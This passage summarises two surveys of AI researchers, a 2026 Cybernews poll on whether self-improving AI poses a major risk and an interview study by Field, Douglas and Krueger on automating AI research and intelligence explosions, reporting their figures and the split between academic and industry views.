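Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. At least one in ten must have given both answers, so the researchers don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Most respondents thought the biggest dangers would come from how people use AI.

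Researchers also disagree about self-improvement, which affects how large an AI's advantage might become. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. People at the companies can see unreleased systems, but they also have more incentive to believe their work is about to change the world.
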